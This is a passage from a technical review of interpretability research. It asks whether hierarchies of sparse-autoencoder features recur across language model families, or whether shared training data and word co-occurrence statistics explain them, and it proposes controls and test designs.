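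The 0.45 is well above the value for raw activations, but 0.77 is the fairer comparison because even dictionaries for the same model don't agree perfectly. That ceiling is only approximate, since it comes from one pair of seeds on one model.

Matching features after training leaves few edges of a feature tree to test. Only about 35% of features had a cross-model correlation above 0.5, which is a lenient threshold. If the two ends of an edge matched independently, both would pass it for about 12% of edges. Many of the unmatched concepts may be present in both models but split differently by the two dictionaries.

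### One dictionary for several models

SharedSAE, the method that Ognev and colleagues propose, avoids matching by giving all the models one list of features. Each model $m$ has its own encoder, which produces activations $a_m$ for the 32,768 shared features, and its own decoder. For each piece of text, the models jointly select 128 features:

$$I = \text{TopK}_{128}\left(\sum_{m} \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert}\right).$$

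Dividing by the length of $a_m$ stops the model with the largest activations from dominating the selection. In half of the training steps, the selection uses only one randomly chosen model, so that each model can later be used without the others.

The main part of the loss adds two kinds of reconstruction error for the $N$ models:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_m \text{err}(x_m, \hat{x}_m) + \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{m \neq m'} \text{err}(x_{m'}, \hat{x}_{m \to m'}).$$

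In the first sum, each model's features reconstruct its own activation $x_m$. In the second, the same features reconstruct the activations of every other model $m'$, after an adjustment for scale. Feature 8319, for example, fires on the word "free" in all four models.

The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations on average, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. When 128 features were selected separately for each model, an average of 59 were the same in all four models. Shuffling features of similar frequency left about three in common.

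Kim and colleagues instead used the adapters to bring the models into the common space, then trained a single shared SAE there, with 32 active features per input. For each pair of models given the same text, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either. This overlap was 0.591 to 0.614 among the four original models, which means that two models shared about 24 of their 32 active features. OLMo-2-7B, which they added after freezing the space, had an overlap of 0.602 to 0.613 with the others.

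### Whether a shared dictionary tests for common structure

Both designs train for the agreement they later measure. In Kim and colleagues' interface, the adapters learn to map a text to nearly the same vector whichever model processed it. An SAE given nearly identical vectors will activate nearly the same features. The overlap of about 0.6 therefore measures how well the alignment worked more than what the models had in common beforehand.

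Kim and colleagues also screened the models before training the interface, by checking whether a linear map could translate between each candidate and Llama-3.2-3B. Four of nine candidates passed. For these, the map identified the right text among 4,096 at least 98.6% of the time, compared with at most 4.7% for the other five, which included Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B. The reported overlap applies only to models that had passed this test.

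Failing this test does not show that a model has different concepts. Differences in scale or a few extreme activations might make a simple linear map fail even when two models represent much the same things. Ognev and colleagues note that typical activation lengths in their four models differ by three orders of magnitude, and their method corrects for this. SharedSAE included a smaller Gemma 3 model without difficulty.

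Joint selection can also inflate agreement, so scores from separate selection are more informative for any shared dictionary. Ognev and colleagues trained SPARC, an earlier method, on their four models. Its features had a median correlation of 0.94 across models with joint selection and zero with separate selection. Most of the drop came from rarely used features. In pairs that included Gemma, which used only about 7,700 features, the correlation with separate selection was still 0.74 to 0.77.

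SharedSAE's solo score of 0.79 is better evidence, but training still contributes to it. In an earlier version of the experiment, removing the second sum from the loss lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. The models still selected features jointly, so the 0.70 also reflects some training pressure.

In the strongest control, Ognev and colleagues trained a dictionary on three models, froze it, and trained only a new encoder and decoder for the fourth. On average, the dictionary explained 98% as much variance as a separate SAE trained for the fourth model. The fourth model did not affect which features the dictionary contained, so the result is hard to attribute to forced sharing alone. Repeating the test with an untrained network in place of the fourth model would show how much a flexible encoder and decoder can achieve without learned structure in the network.

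The researchers also tested the method on artificial data, planting 512 known concepts in three synthetic models with 256, 192 and 128 dimensions. The shared dictionary recovered the concepts as well as separate SAEs did when matched afterwards, and recovery collapsed in a control with no sharing. This suggests that imposing one dictionary does not worsen recovery when the concepts are common to all the models. The test scored each concept separately, so it does not show whether the method would preserve links between them.

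The shared dictionary is poor evidence of which concepts are specific to one model. A search of its 32,768 features found 24 that responded in only one model, but training favours features that several models can use, so a concept specific to one model is unlikely to enter the dictionary. Such concepts may account for some of the variance that separate dictionaries explain and the shared one misses.

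Changing the text used for the comparison made only a modest difference. The median correlation was 0.72 on Wikipedia, which the dictionary was not trained on. The dictionary therefore works on more than its own training text, but this comparison did not vary the text that the language models were trained on.

Features from different models that fire together can still have different effects. Ognev and colleagues added the same shared feature to two models and listed the 30 tokens whose probability scores rose most in each. The median overlap between the lists was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched features. The overlap was low partly because the models can promote different words for the same concept. For example, a geology feature promoted English terms in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen.

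One of the controls compares relations between features using representational similarity analysis. For the features that all four models used, the researchers computed the similarity between every pair of decoder directions in one model and compared the results with those for the same pairs in another. Agreement was only 0.31, though shuffled pairs gave zero.

Features therefore match much better across models in when they fire than in how their directions relate to one another. Hierarchies could explain part of the gap, because the data do not determine the direction of a child that always fires with its parent. The models may also arrange the same features differently. In either case, edges based on activation coverage are more likely to recur across model families than edges based on directions.

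### How concepts relate to one another

Researchers can avoid the problems of dictionaries by choosing the concepts in advance. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov et al., 2026) did this for 1,036 concepts related to AI safety, such as honesty and compassion. Language models wrote 1,000 stories that expressed each concept and 1,000 that expressed its opposite. The difference between a model's average activations on the two sets gave a direction for the concept.

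The comparison of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B used the relations between concept directions, because the directions themselves are not comparable across models. Each concept's similarity profile lists its cosine with each of the other 1,035 concepts. The rank correlation between two models' profiles for the same concept had a median of 0.987. Even for "exact closed-form solution", one of the least consistent concepts, it was 0.868.

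Related concepts also had similar directions in each model. Clustering the Qwen directions produced families such as "cooperation and compromise" and "hiding and deflecting". For three of these families, the table gives the average cosine between members in each model.

| Concept family found in Qwen | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation and compromise (29 concepts) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
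| Hiding and deflecting (45 concepts) | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Creativity and imagination (63 concepts) | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

Random sets of the same size averaged about 0.07. These families resemble sibling groups in a feature tree but have no parent feature. The table shows that Qwen's groups are also coherent in the other models, but not that clustering Llama's or Gemma's directions would produce the same groups.

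Much of this close agreement may come from the stories, which were the same for all three models. A simple classifier using only word counts could usually distinguish a concept's stories from its opposite's, with a median AUROC of 0.986. If stories about warmth and empathy use similar words, any model that registers those words may place the two concepts close together. In a test on ten concepts, replacing the 60 most distinctive words left eight of the Qwen directions almost unchanged, with cosines of at least 0.94. The directions are therefore unlikely to depend on a few telltale words, but the rest of the vocabulary could still matter. Computing the same similarity profiles from word counts alone would show how much of the agreement requires a language model.

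Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, reports lower agreement but uses stronger controls. The study covers 14 small language models from six families and 33 types of factual relation, such as a person's citizenship or a product's manufacturer. For each relation, Vicidomini compared pairs of sentences that differed in one word, which made one true and the other false. The main direction of difference between their activations is the truth axis for that relation. Vicidomini then computed the cosines between all the truth axes within each model and correlated them across models to measure how similarly the models arrange the relations.

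Any such measurement is noisy, so two models could disagree merely because each estimate is unreliable. Vicidomini repeated the measurement on each model with four samples of sentences to obtain reliabilities $r_A$ and $r_B$, and corrected the observed agreement $r_{AB}$ accordingly:

$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_A r_B}}.$$

For example, if the reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.90, two models with the same underlying arrangement would agree at only 0.85. Correcting for this would raise an observed agreement of 0.70 to 0.82.

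Corrected agreement averaged 0.861 for the 15 pairs of models within a family and 0.786 for the 76 pairs across families. The 91 values ranged from 0.488 to 0.983. Most of the arrangement therefore recurs across families, though models in the same family agree somewhat more.

The sentences alone don't explain the result. In an early layer, the average agreement across the 55 model pairs tested was only 0.027. At the embeddings, before any processing, the axes for all the relations were identical, so there was no arrangement to compare across models.

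The difference between 0.861 and 0.786 is less certain than it looks. Five Qwen models supply ten of the 15 within-family pairs, and some of the 15 consist of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, which were not trained separately. The 91 pairs reuse the same 14 models, so the published standard error of 0.020 is probably too small. The main analysis also included only relations on which both models distinguished true from false sentences reasonably well, and this selection favours agreement.

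Tree comparisons could correct for disagreement between dictionary seeds in the same way.

### From text to images

A vision-language model may be built from an existing language model, so comparing the two does not necessarily test agreement across separately trained models. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared seven vision-language models with the language models they were built from. They transformed each model's output vectors for words in a way designed to reveal hierarchy, then measured the similarities between concepts. The patterns of similarity agreed at 0.95 to 0.99 within each pair, but each model's pattern agreed with WordNet at only 0.38 to 0.43.

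Both models in a pair started from the same weights, so the high correlation mainly shows that training on images preserved the existing arrangement. A network trained on images alone might develop a different hierarchy.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes that stronger kind of claim. It holds that as networks grow, their representations become more alike, even when one learns from images and another from text. A common measure of such similarity is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For the same $n$ inputs, let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ be the two networks' activation vectors after subtracting their averages. The linear version is

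$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is high when the inputs have the same pattern of similarities in both networks, and its maximum is 1.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger networks can score higher on such measures without being more alike. One reason is that greater width alone can raise the score. For two unrelated sets of $n$ random vectors with $d$ independent dimensions of equal variance, CKA is about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.5 for 1,000 dimensions and 0.8 for 4,000. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the effect is usually smaller.

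Depth has a similar effect, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score. A 24-layer network and a 32-layer network give 768 comparisons, and the best of that many scores is likely to be high by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling how inputs are matched between the two networks. They measure similarity on many shuffled versions, use the results to set a threshold, and count only similarity above it. When the original analysis reports the best pair of layers, they also take the best pair in each shuffled version.

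After this correction, the convergence reported by global measures such as CKA largely disappeared. Agreement on which inputs lie closest to a given input remained significant, even across modalities, but agreement on the exact distances between those neighbours did not. Width affects neighbourhood measures less, since two unrelated networks compared on 1,000 inputs would share only about 1% of each input's ten nearest neighbours.

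A cross-model comparison needs an untrained baseline as well as a shuffled one, because models can agree before they have learned anything. Another 2026 study found a CKA of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. Untrained networks may largely preserve the similarities between their inputs, and training may then change those similarities differently in each network. A shuffled baseline would not reveal this source of agreement, because shuffling also destroys the similarities.

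### Sibling groups and top-level branches

None of these studies compares whole feature trees across model families. Gröger and colleagues' result suggests that small groups of siblings may recur where top-level branches do not, but this has not been tested. For example, every model might place bebop and swing close together, while one groups music with dance and another groups it with mathematics. Branches might also join at different depths, since local distances did not agree.

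The inference is a large step because Gröger and colleagues compared the positions of inputs, not features. Scherbakov and colleagues also found evidence against it in language models. The six broadest patterns in the models' concept directions matched across all three, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.99. The broadest, which separated positive from negative concepts, accounted for 23% to 25% of the variation in each model. The inference is therefore more plausible for comparisons between text and images than between language models.

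A "music" feature could appear in every model and still belong to a different larger branch in each. This would be compatible with the earlier expectation that broad features recur more reliably than narrow ones when only the dictionary seed changes.

Researchers could test the inference by taking sets of three matched features and checking which two join first in each tree. "Bebop", "swing" and "techno" would test the arrangement within music, while "jazz", "dance" and "algebra" would test the level above. Chance agreement is one in three at either level, provided that one pair clearly joins first in each tree and neither tree is biased towards particular pairs. Agreement on sibling pairs and agreement on top-level branches would be harder to compare directly, because two features are much more likely to share a large branch by chance than a small sibling group.

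As in the comparison of layers, the test needs at least two dictionary seeds for each model. Low agreement between models on the top-level sets would point to a difference between the models only if trees from different seeds of the same model agreed on those sets.

A first attempt would be fairly easy with a shared dictionary. Ognev and colleagues' features already correspond across four models, so researchers could run each model alone on the same text, compute activation coverage from its own activations, and draw a separate tree for each. They would need to check how many edges recur only because training made the features fire together. They should also repeat the comparison with separately trained dictionaries, because a shared dictionary cannot show whether each model would have produced the same features without the others.

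## Shared training data as a rival explanation

Separately trained models usually share much of their training data, because developers draw on many of the same web crawls, encyclopaedias and code collections, and some also use text generated by other models. A branch that recurs in four model families could come from a regularity in the shared data, in which case four models would be little better evidence than one.

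Suppose an incorrect branch has a 20% chance of appearing in any one model. If the errors are independent, it will appear in all four models only 0.16% of the time. If the error comes from text that all four were trained on, that figure could be as high as 20%. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) takes a sceptical view of agreement between models in general, calling what remains after training "the residue of shared architecture and shared data statistics".

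### Two sources of data

A feature tree depends on two bodies of text. The model learns from the first during pretraining. Researchers then run the second through the model and train the dictionary on the activations. Two trees could agree because they share either text.

| Models' pretraining text | Dictionaries' training text | Data that could explain recurring edges |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | Either text |
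| Shared | Different | The pretraining text |
| Different | Shared | The dictionaries' text |
| Different | Different | Only regularities common to the different texts |

Most comparisons between model families fall in or near the first row. A shared dictionary, for example, has to be trained on every model's activations for the same passages. The results for random networks suggested that the text used to train the dictionaries could matter even if the models had learned nothing.

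### How word counts can produce a tree

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, show how a hierarchy can arise from nothing more than how often pairs of words appear near each other. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur close together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ their separate frequencies. The normalised co-occurrence is

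$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\frac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}.$$

It is zero for words that meet only as often as chance predicts and positive for words that meet more often.

Word2vec, an early method for turning words into vectors, learns only from such counts. Its vectors can be approximated using the eigenvectors of $M$. Each eigenvector gives every word a score, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly that pattern of scores is present in $M$. A word's coordinate on each axis is its score in the corresponding eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue. Vectors with $d$ coordinates keep the $d$ strongest patterns.

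Nava and Wyart then assume that $M_{ij}$ is positive, depends only on the number of steps between two words in WordNet, and falls as that distance grows. In a symmetrical binary tree, swapping the two branches below any node leaves all these distances unchanged. Each eigenvector can therefore be chosen either to vary only with depth in the tree or to contrast the two branches below a single node. They also prove that the strongest contrast at a higher node has an eigenvalue at least as large as the strongest contrast at a lower one, so the broad divisions come first in order of eigenvalue.

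Four words are enough to show the effect. Suppose that "bebop" and "swing" appear together three times as often as chance predicts, as do "techno" and "trance", while every other pair appears together 1.67 times as often. Suppose also that each word appears near another use of itself seven times as often as chance predicts. The formula then gives

| | bebop | swing | techno | trance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
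| bebop | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| swing | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| techno | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| trance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The eigenvectors, with scores in the same word order, are

| Scores | Eigenvalue | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 3.5 | None |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1.5 | Jazz against electronic music |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | Bebop against swing |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 0.5 | Techno against trance |

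With two coordinates, "bebop" and "swing" have identical vectors, far from those of "techno" and "trance". The remaining coordinates separate the words within each pair. The result is a small tree, although the calculation used only counts.

A different corpus would give a different tree. If "bebop" appeared mostly with "techno", and "swing" with "trance", the strongest contrast would put "bebop" and "techno" on the same side. Any models whose vectors followed those co-occurrence counts would share this arrangement, whatever their seeds or architectures.

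Real text fits the assumption reasonably well. In a taxonomy of organisms, Nava and Wyart's fitted curve falls by about 71% with each step in WordNet. To test the predicted geometry, they sampled binary trees of 15 words from many parts of WordNet, up to 5,000 for each top-level word. They compared the leading $k$ eigenvectors in the data, $U_k$, with those in the theory, $V_k$:

$$g(k) = \frac{1}{k}\lVert U_k^\top V_k\rVert_F^2.$$

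The score is 1 if the two sets span the same space. Both word2vec and the language model Gemma 2B scored well above a baseline with shuffled words. The Gemma vectors were its unembedding vectors, which the model uses to score each possible next token.

The theory also reproduces a pattern that Park and colleagues had explained by its usefulness to the model. In Gemma, the difference between the vectors for a child concept and its parent is nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector. Vectors computed from the fitted co-occurrence curve alone show the same pattern, so the pattern is not evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies in the model.

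The case is stronger for word2vec than for language models. Word2vec learns from co-occurrence by design, whereas Gemma could have acquired the same geometry in another way. The tests also left out ambiguous words and used output vectors, whereas researchers usually train SAEs on intermediate layers. Still, the theory suggests that a tree built from word counts in the training text would be a useful baseline for cross-model recurrence. If most of the edges that recur across models also appear in that tree, their recurrence is weak evidence of anything beyond the counts.

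### An earlier theory of broad-to-narrow learning

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) had already derived a similar order for learning over time. It studied deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps, trained to list an item's properties. One example has a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. If all four grow, both animals move, both plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, then each item has three properties and shares two with its nearest relative and one with each of the others. The table of these counts is exactly twice the co-occurrence matrix above, so it has the same contrasts.

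The network learns strong contrasts first. If $s$ is the strength of a contrast in the data (a singular value), $\tau$ sets the time scale and $\epsilon$ is the small starting value, the learning time is about

$$t = \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}.$$

In this example, the contrast between animals and plants is about 1.7 times as strong as the one between canary and salmon. The finer contrast therefore takes roughly 1.7 times as long to learn, if we ignore the logarithm.

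Networks that start from different small random weights end with the same internal arrangement, apart from a rotation. Similarities between items would therefore match exactly across model seeds, and the training data alone would explain the match.

The data also determine which categories the network can learn at all. For noisy data with $N_o$ items and $N_f$ features, a category of $K_o$ items that tend to share $K_f$ features has coherence

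$$C = \text{SNR}\,\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}},$$

where SNR measures how much more common those features are inside the category than outside it. The network does not learn a category whose coherence is 1 or less. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features scores 1.26 and passes. One with 30 of each scores 0.71, so every such network trained on these data would lack it. Agreement on a missing branch can therefore come from the data too.

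### An invented taxonomy in the training text

An experiment with language models shows directly that training text can create a hierarchy. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented a binary tree with eight entities at its tips and gave them nonsense names such as "bisder" and "ruper". Entities on the same branch shared invented properties. The training text stated which entity had which property but never stated the categories.

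The researchers continued pretraining partly trained versions of Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B on ordinary text. For 5,000 steps, they also put the invented facts into four of the 32 sequences in each batch, so that the facts made up about 2% to 4% of the tokens. Clustering the models' internal vectors for the eight names then recovered the tree perfectly from OLMo 2 1B and almost perfectly from Pythia 160M. It had not recovered the tree from either model before the invented facts were added. Eight names fit into a balanced binary tree in 315 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck.

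The tree also affected the models' predictions. Models gave an entity a higher probability of having a new property if they had learned that property for its sibling rather than for a more distant entity. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, and it faded after the invented facts stopped appearing. When later training regrouped the same names into a conflicting taxonomy, the models' predictions came to follow the new groups, though less strongly than in models that had never learned the old ones.

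Shared properties in text are therefore enough to produce a hierarchy in a language model, at least at this scale. OLMo 2 and Pythia both learned the hierarchy, despite having different architectures, tokenizers and pretraining corpora. If both learned from the same invented sentences, their trees would agree almost perfectly even though the entities in them do not exist.

Each sentence paired an entity with a property, and the sentences came in random order, so siblings did not systematically appear next to each other. Only their shared properties linked them. A baseline count tree should therefore compare the contexts in which words appear as well as how often they appear together.

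The experiment does not show that natural hierarchies come only from text statistics. The invented tree was small, balanced and free of exceptions, and the researchers clustered vectors for whole names instead of extracting dictionary features. Larger models trained on the same amount of data also generalised less along the taxonomy, possibly because they memorised individual facts faster. An edge might therefore appear in one model but not in another of a different size, even when their training text supported it equally.

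### Changing the dictionary's text

Researchers can change a dictionary's training text with little compute, because they don't have to retrain the language model. Peng and colleagues did this for their two embedding models, using dictionaries of 16,384 features with 64 active at a time. They used five bodies of text: the full collection of datasets, the datasets built from Wikipedia, the remaining datasets, and two groups made by dividing the full collection at random.

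Between 26% and 59% of feature directions matched across pairs of dictionaries, and matching by activation gave a similar range, from 22% to 61%. By comparison, at most 15% of principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, matched, and the median was 1%. The features depend much less on the choice of text than principal components do, so similarity between the texts alone is unlikely to explain the overlap.

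However, every comparison used the same underlying model, so these results belong in the second row of the table above and cannot show what would happen if the model had learned from different text. Some of the ten pairs also overlap because the full collection contains the smaller ones, and only two pairs are separate by design. The higher percentages may partly come from shared passages.

Changing the text probably reduces matches more than changing the seed does. A new seed alone preserved 87% of directions in a Gemini dictionary of 4,096 features and 54.5% in one of 32,768. The rate for a dictionary of 16,384 features would probably fall between those figures, and most of the range for different texts lies below them.

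Results from GPT-2 small are clearer. Two dictionaries of 12,288 features, trained on the same web text from different seeds, shared about 55% of their features. When only the training text differed, two dictionaries shared 29% if both were trained on broad collections, and 6% if one was trained on a broad collection and the other on simple children's stories. None of these figures comes from one-to-one matching.

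The choice of training text can change how well different seeds agree. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries for Pythia 2.8B on several kinds of text. Dictionaries from two seeds shared 29% of their features when trained on text the model had generated, but only 13% when trained on FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers unlike the model's pretraining data. For Pythia 1.4B, the figures were 71% and 61%. For other models, ordinary web text usually gave slightly better agreement than self-generated text, so the problem seems to be text unlike the pretraining data, not all text from outside the model.

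A comparison of feature trees that changes the dictionary's training text therefore needs a control in which only the seed changes. It should also compute activation coverage for both dictionaries on the same separate text. Otherwise an edge could disappear because the new text contains few examples of the child feature, even if both dictionaries have the same features.

### Text as evidence about the world

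A tree that comes from text may still describe something real, because what people write depends partly on how things are. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show this for time and place in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. In many models, the vectors for the twelve months form a circle in calendar order. The researchers found that how often two months appear together depends mainly on the time between them, and proved that such counts produce a circle in word2vec. A similar argument explains why the vectors for US states partly reproduce a map.

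The circle survives even without the direct evidence for it. Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from the counts for English Wikipedia, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out "May" because the word has other meanings.) Many other words carry seasonal information. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". The researchers model this by giving each word $i$ a time of year $t_i$ at which it is most common:

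$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\bigl(1 + g(t - t_i)\bigr),$$

where $t$ is the season and $g$ is largest at zero. The season affects so many words that deleting a few pairs hardly changes the strongest eigenvectors. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, while number words were not.

In this case the shared data explain the agreement between models, and the seasons help explain the data. Biological classification could work the same way. Common descent gives related species similar bodies, so people describe them in similar words. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) interprets agreement along these lines, as models converging on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. This interpretation leaves open what the underlying reality is like.

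The reply works better for some branches than for others. People often mention spiders together with insects, although spiders belong to a different class of animals. A model that grouped them would reflect how people write but not how biologists classify animals. Sobotka and colleagues' taxonomy is the extreme case, because nothing in the world corresponds to it.

Models may group concepts more by topic than by meaning. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared pairs of related concepts with pairs of near-synonyms that look different. Only one of four models grouped the near-synonyms reliably at every layer tested, while two grouped the related concepts reliably. The evidence is weak because there were only 12 pairs of each kind, but it fits the co-occurrence account.

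### Designs that would separate the explanations

Testing whether shared training data explains the recurrence requires models trained on corpora that differ in kind, such as reviews by jazz critics and textbooks on music theory. Using corpora that only have no documents in common is a weaker test. Two random halves of the same web crawl have nearly the same word frequencies, so agreement between models trained on them would rule out only the influence of particular documents. No study discussed here has compared feature trees from models pretrained on corpora that differ in kind.

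Training models on different languages changes the data more. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared small models from the Goldfish family, each trained on a single language. They gave pairs of models the same sentences in translation and measured similarity with CKA. Across 36 language pairs, the average similarity at the last layer was 0.78, compared with 0.17 when they shuffled the translations. An audit found at most 0.1% English in the other languages' training text, so contamination is unlikely to explain the result.

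Similarity was higher for English and German (0.82) than for Chinese and Arabic (0.64), and it rose with the amount of training data. The match was much weaker for individual words (0.38, against 0.03 for the shuffled baseline). Names, numbers and sentence length may account for part of the agreement on whole sentences. But a rotated activation from the English model could change the German model's answer to a factual question, usually to the English model's answer. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) also reports shared structure in separately trained English, Chinese and French models.

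Neither study compared trees. Comparing trees across languages would be a good test of branches that depend on a word with several meanings, such as CLIP's "pool", but a weaker test of "jazz", since French critics also write about Coltrane as a jazz musician. Language can also affect subtler relations. *Double Trouble* (2026) found that adding a second language to a model's training can shift an English concept along a contrast such as individual versus collective, and that the direction of the shift depends on the language added.

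Comparing a language model with a model trained on images or sound can remove words from one side of the comparison. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 vision models and 19 language models. It aligned each pair of models with a single rotation, then compared their directions from one concept to another, such as from cat to dog. The average cosine similarity was 0.91 between language models, 0.73 between vision models and 0.49 between a vision model and a language model. It was near zero for untrained networks.

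The 0.49 is some of the best evidence against an explanation based only on shared text. It would be stronger if it came only from vision models trained without captions, but the set included CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images paired with text. Shang and colleagues also report that the difference between a child concept and its parent is nearly perpendicular to the parent. This is less informative because, if a parent's vector is the average of its children's, the differences must average to zero along the parent's direction whatever the network has learned.

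The most direct test would change the co-occurrences but keep the facts. Karkada and colleagues changed the co-occurrences of month names, and Chiang and colleagues had earlier deleted sentences that contained both words of an analogy pair. In both cases the geometry survived. These experiments studied word vectors, not hierarchies, but they show that deleting direct pairs is too mild a change. A test would also have to alter the other words that carry the same information.

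Using Sobotka and colleagues' invented entities, a researcher could mention every entity with every property equally often, but make some sentences assertions and the others denials. The facts would still form a tree, but the counts of which entities and properties occur together would not. If the tree appeared in the model's features anyway, the model must have used what the sentences meant. Its absence would support the co-occurrence account, although small models may also miss the tree because they handle denials badly.

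A first test on natural data could use the Goldfish models. Researchers would train at least two dictionaries for each model on text in its own language, match features by their activations on translated sentences, and draw the edges separately for each language. They would also build a count tree from each model's training corpus. If word counts explain the agreement, most edges that recur between two models should appear in both models' count trees. An edge that recurred between two models but appeared in only one of their count trees would need another explanation.

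## Finding hierarchies that no human taxonomy contains

If a model groups concepts in a way that people do not, a comparison with WordNet will count the grouping as an error. Recurrence can distinguish such a grouping from noise, but not from the method's systematic errors, which also often do not match any human taxonomy.

### Isolating the unfamiliar edges

A researcher would start with a tree from one run and repeat the extraction with several new seeds. They would then keep the edges that recur more often than the null baseline predicts, remove those that a human taxonomy explains, and test the rest by prediction and intervention.

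The removal step should compare features by the inputs on which they fire, not by their labels. An edge counts as explained if the parent and the child each closely fit a human category on labelled data, and the taxonomy places the child's category beneath the parent's. WordNet alone would leave too many edges unexplained, because it arranges words mainly by kind, not by subject. Subject catalogues, parts of speech and spelling patterns would explain many more. The researcher has to choose these sets of categories in advance because, with enough categories to choose from, some combination will fit almost any group of texts.

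This hypothetical example starts with 10,000 edges. An edge counts as correct here if it describes how the model arranges its concepts. To pass the recurrence step, an edge must reappear in at least four of five further runs.

| Edges remaining after each step | Correct | Incorrect | Share incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tree | 3,500 | 6,500 | 65% |
| Edge recurs | 2,700 | 300 | 10% |
| No human taxonomy explains it | 350 | 250 | 42% |
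| Parent predicts child on new data | 300 | 120 | 29% |
| Intervention on parent affects its children | 210 | 12 | 5% |
| Edge passes the same tests in another model | 105 | 3 | 3% |

If an accidental edge had an independent 5% chance of reappearing in each run, fewer than one in 10,000 would pass the recurrence step. Almost all of the 300 incorrect edges that pass are therefore systematic errors.

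Removing the familiar edges raises the share of errors from 10% to 42%. The human taxonomies explain 2,350 of the 2,700 correct edges but only 50 of the 300 incorrect ones, because artefacts rarely match human categories. Absorption is a likely source of these artefacts, since it can produce categories such as "animals except dogs", which no human taxonomy contains. A list of recurring edges that nobody recognises can therefore be much less reliable than the tree it came from.

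The later tests remove most of the errors, but they also discard 245 of the 350 correct unfamiliar edges. The comparison with another model discards 105 of these, since a correct edge can exist in only one model. A researcher studying only that model should omit this comparison. In a real study the researcher would see only the totals, so estimating the error rates would require data with a planted hierarchy.

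### How far learned trees depart from human ones

The species classification allows a numerical comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* trained a Matryoshka SAE on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants, animals and other organisms. The researchers took the 16 images that activated each feature most. For each pair of these images, they found the narrowest group in the species tree that contained both, and they averaged the depths of these groups. A kingdom has depth 1 and a family has depth 5.

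The table compares these depths with the depths expected if each level of the SAE followed the rank that determined its size. The last column gives the average similarity of the images that activate a feature, weighted by how strongly they activate it.

| Level of the SAE | Corresponding rank | Expected depth | Measured depth | Image similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Kingdom | 1 | 3.33 | 0.06 |
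| 1 | Phylum | 2 | 2.92 | 0.08 |
| 2 | Class | 3 | 3.85 | 0.09 |
| 3 | Order | 4 | 3.86 | 0.16 |
| 4 | Family | 5 | 4.06 | 0.24 |

The paper takes the correlation between level and depth as a sign that the two hierarchies can align. But the alignment is loose, since depth rises by only 0.73 over the five levels, compared with the expected 4, and falls at the first step. That fall may not mean much, because the smallest level was sized for only three features.

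Between levels 2 and 3, depth hardly changes while image similarity nearly doubles. The features seem to become narrower in some respect other than species, such as pose, colour or background. This kind of departure is worth investigating when looking for unfamiliar hierarchies, but averages can't show which features cause it.

An average depth can also fail to show that a feature groups species from distant branches of the species tree. Suppose a feature's 16 strongest images show eight white birds of one species and eight white flowers of another. Of the 120 pairs, 56 show a single species, at depth 7, and 64 share only the root, at depth 0. The average is $56 \times 7 / 120 = 3.27$, close to the measured value for level 0, although no group below the root contains both species.

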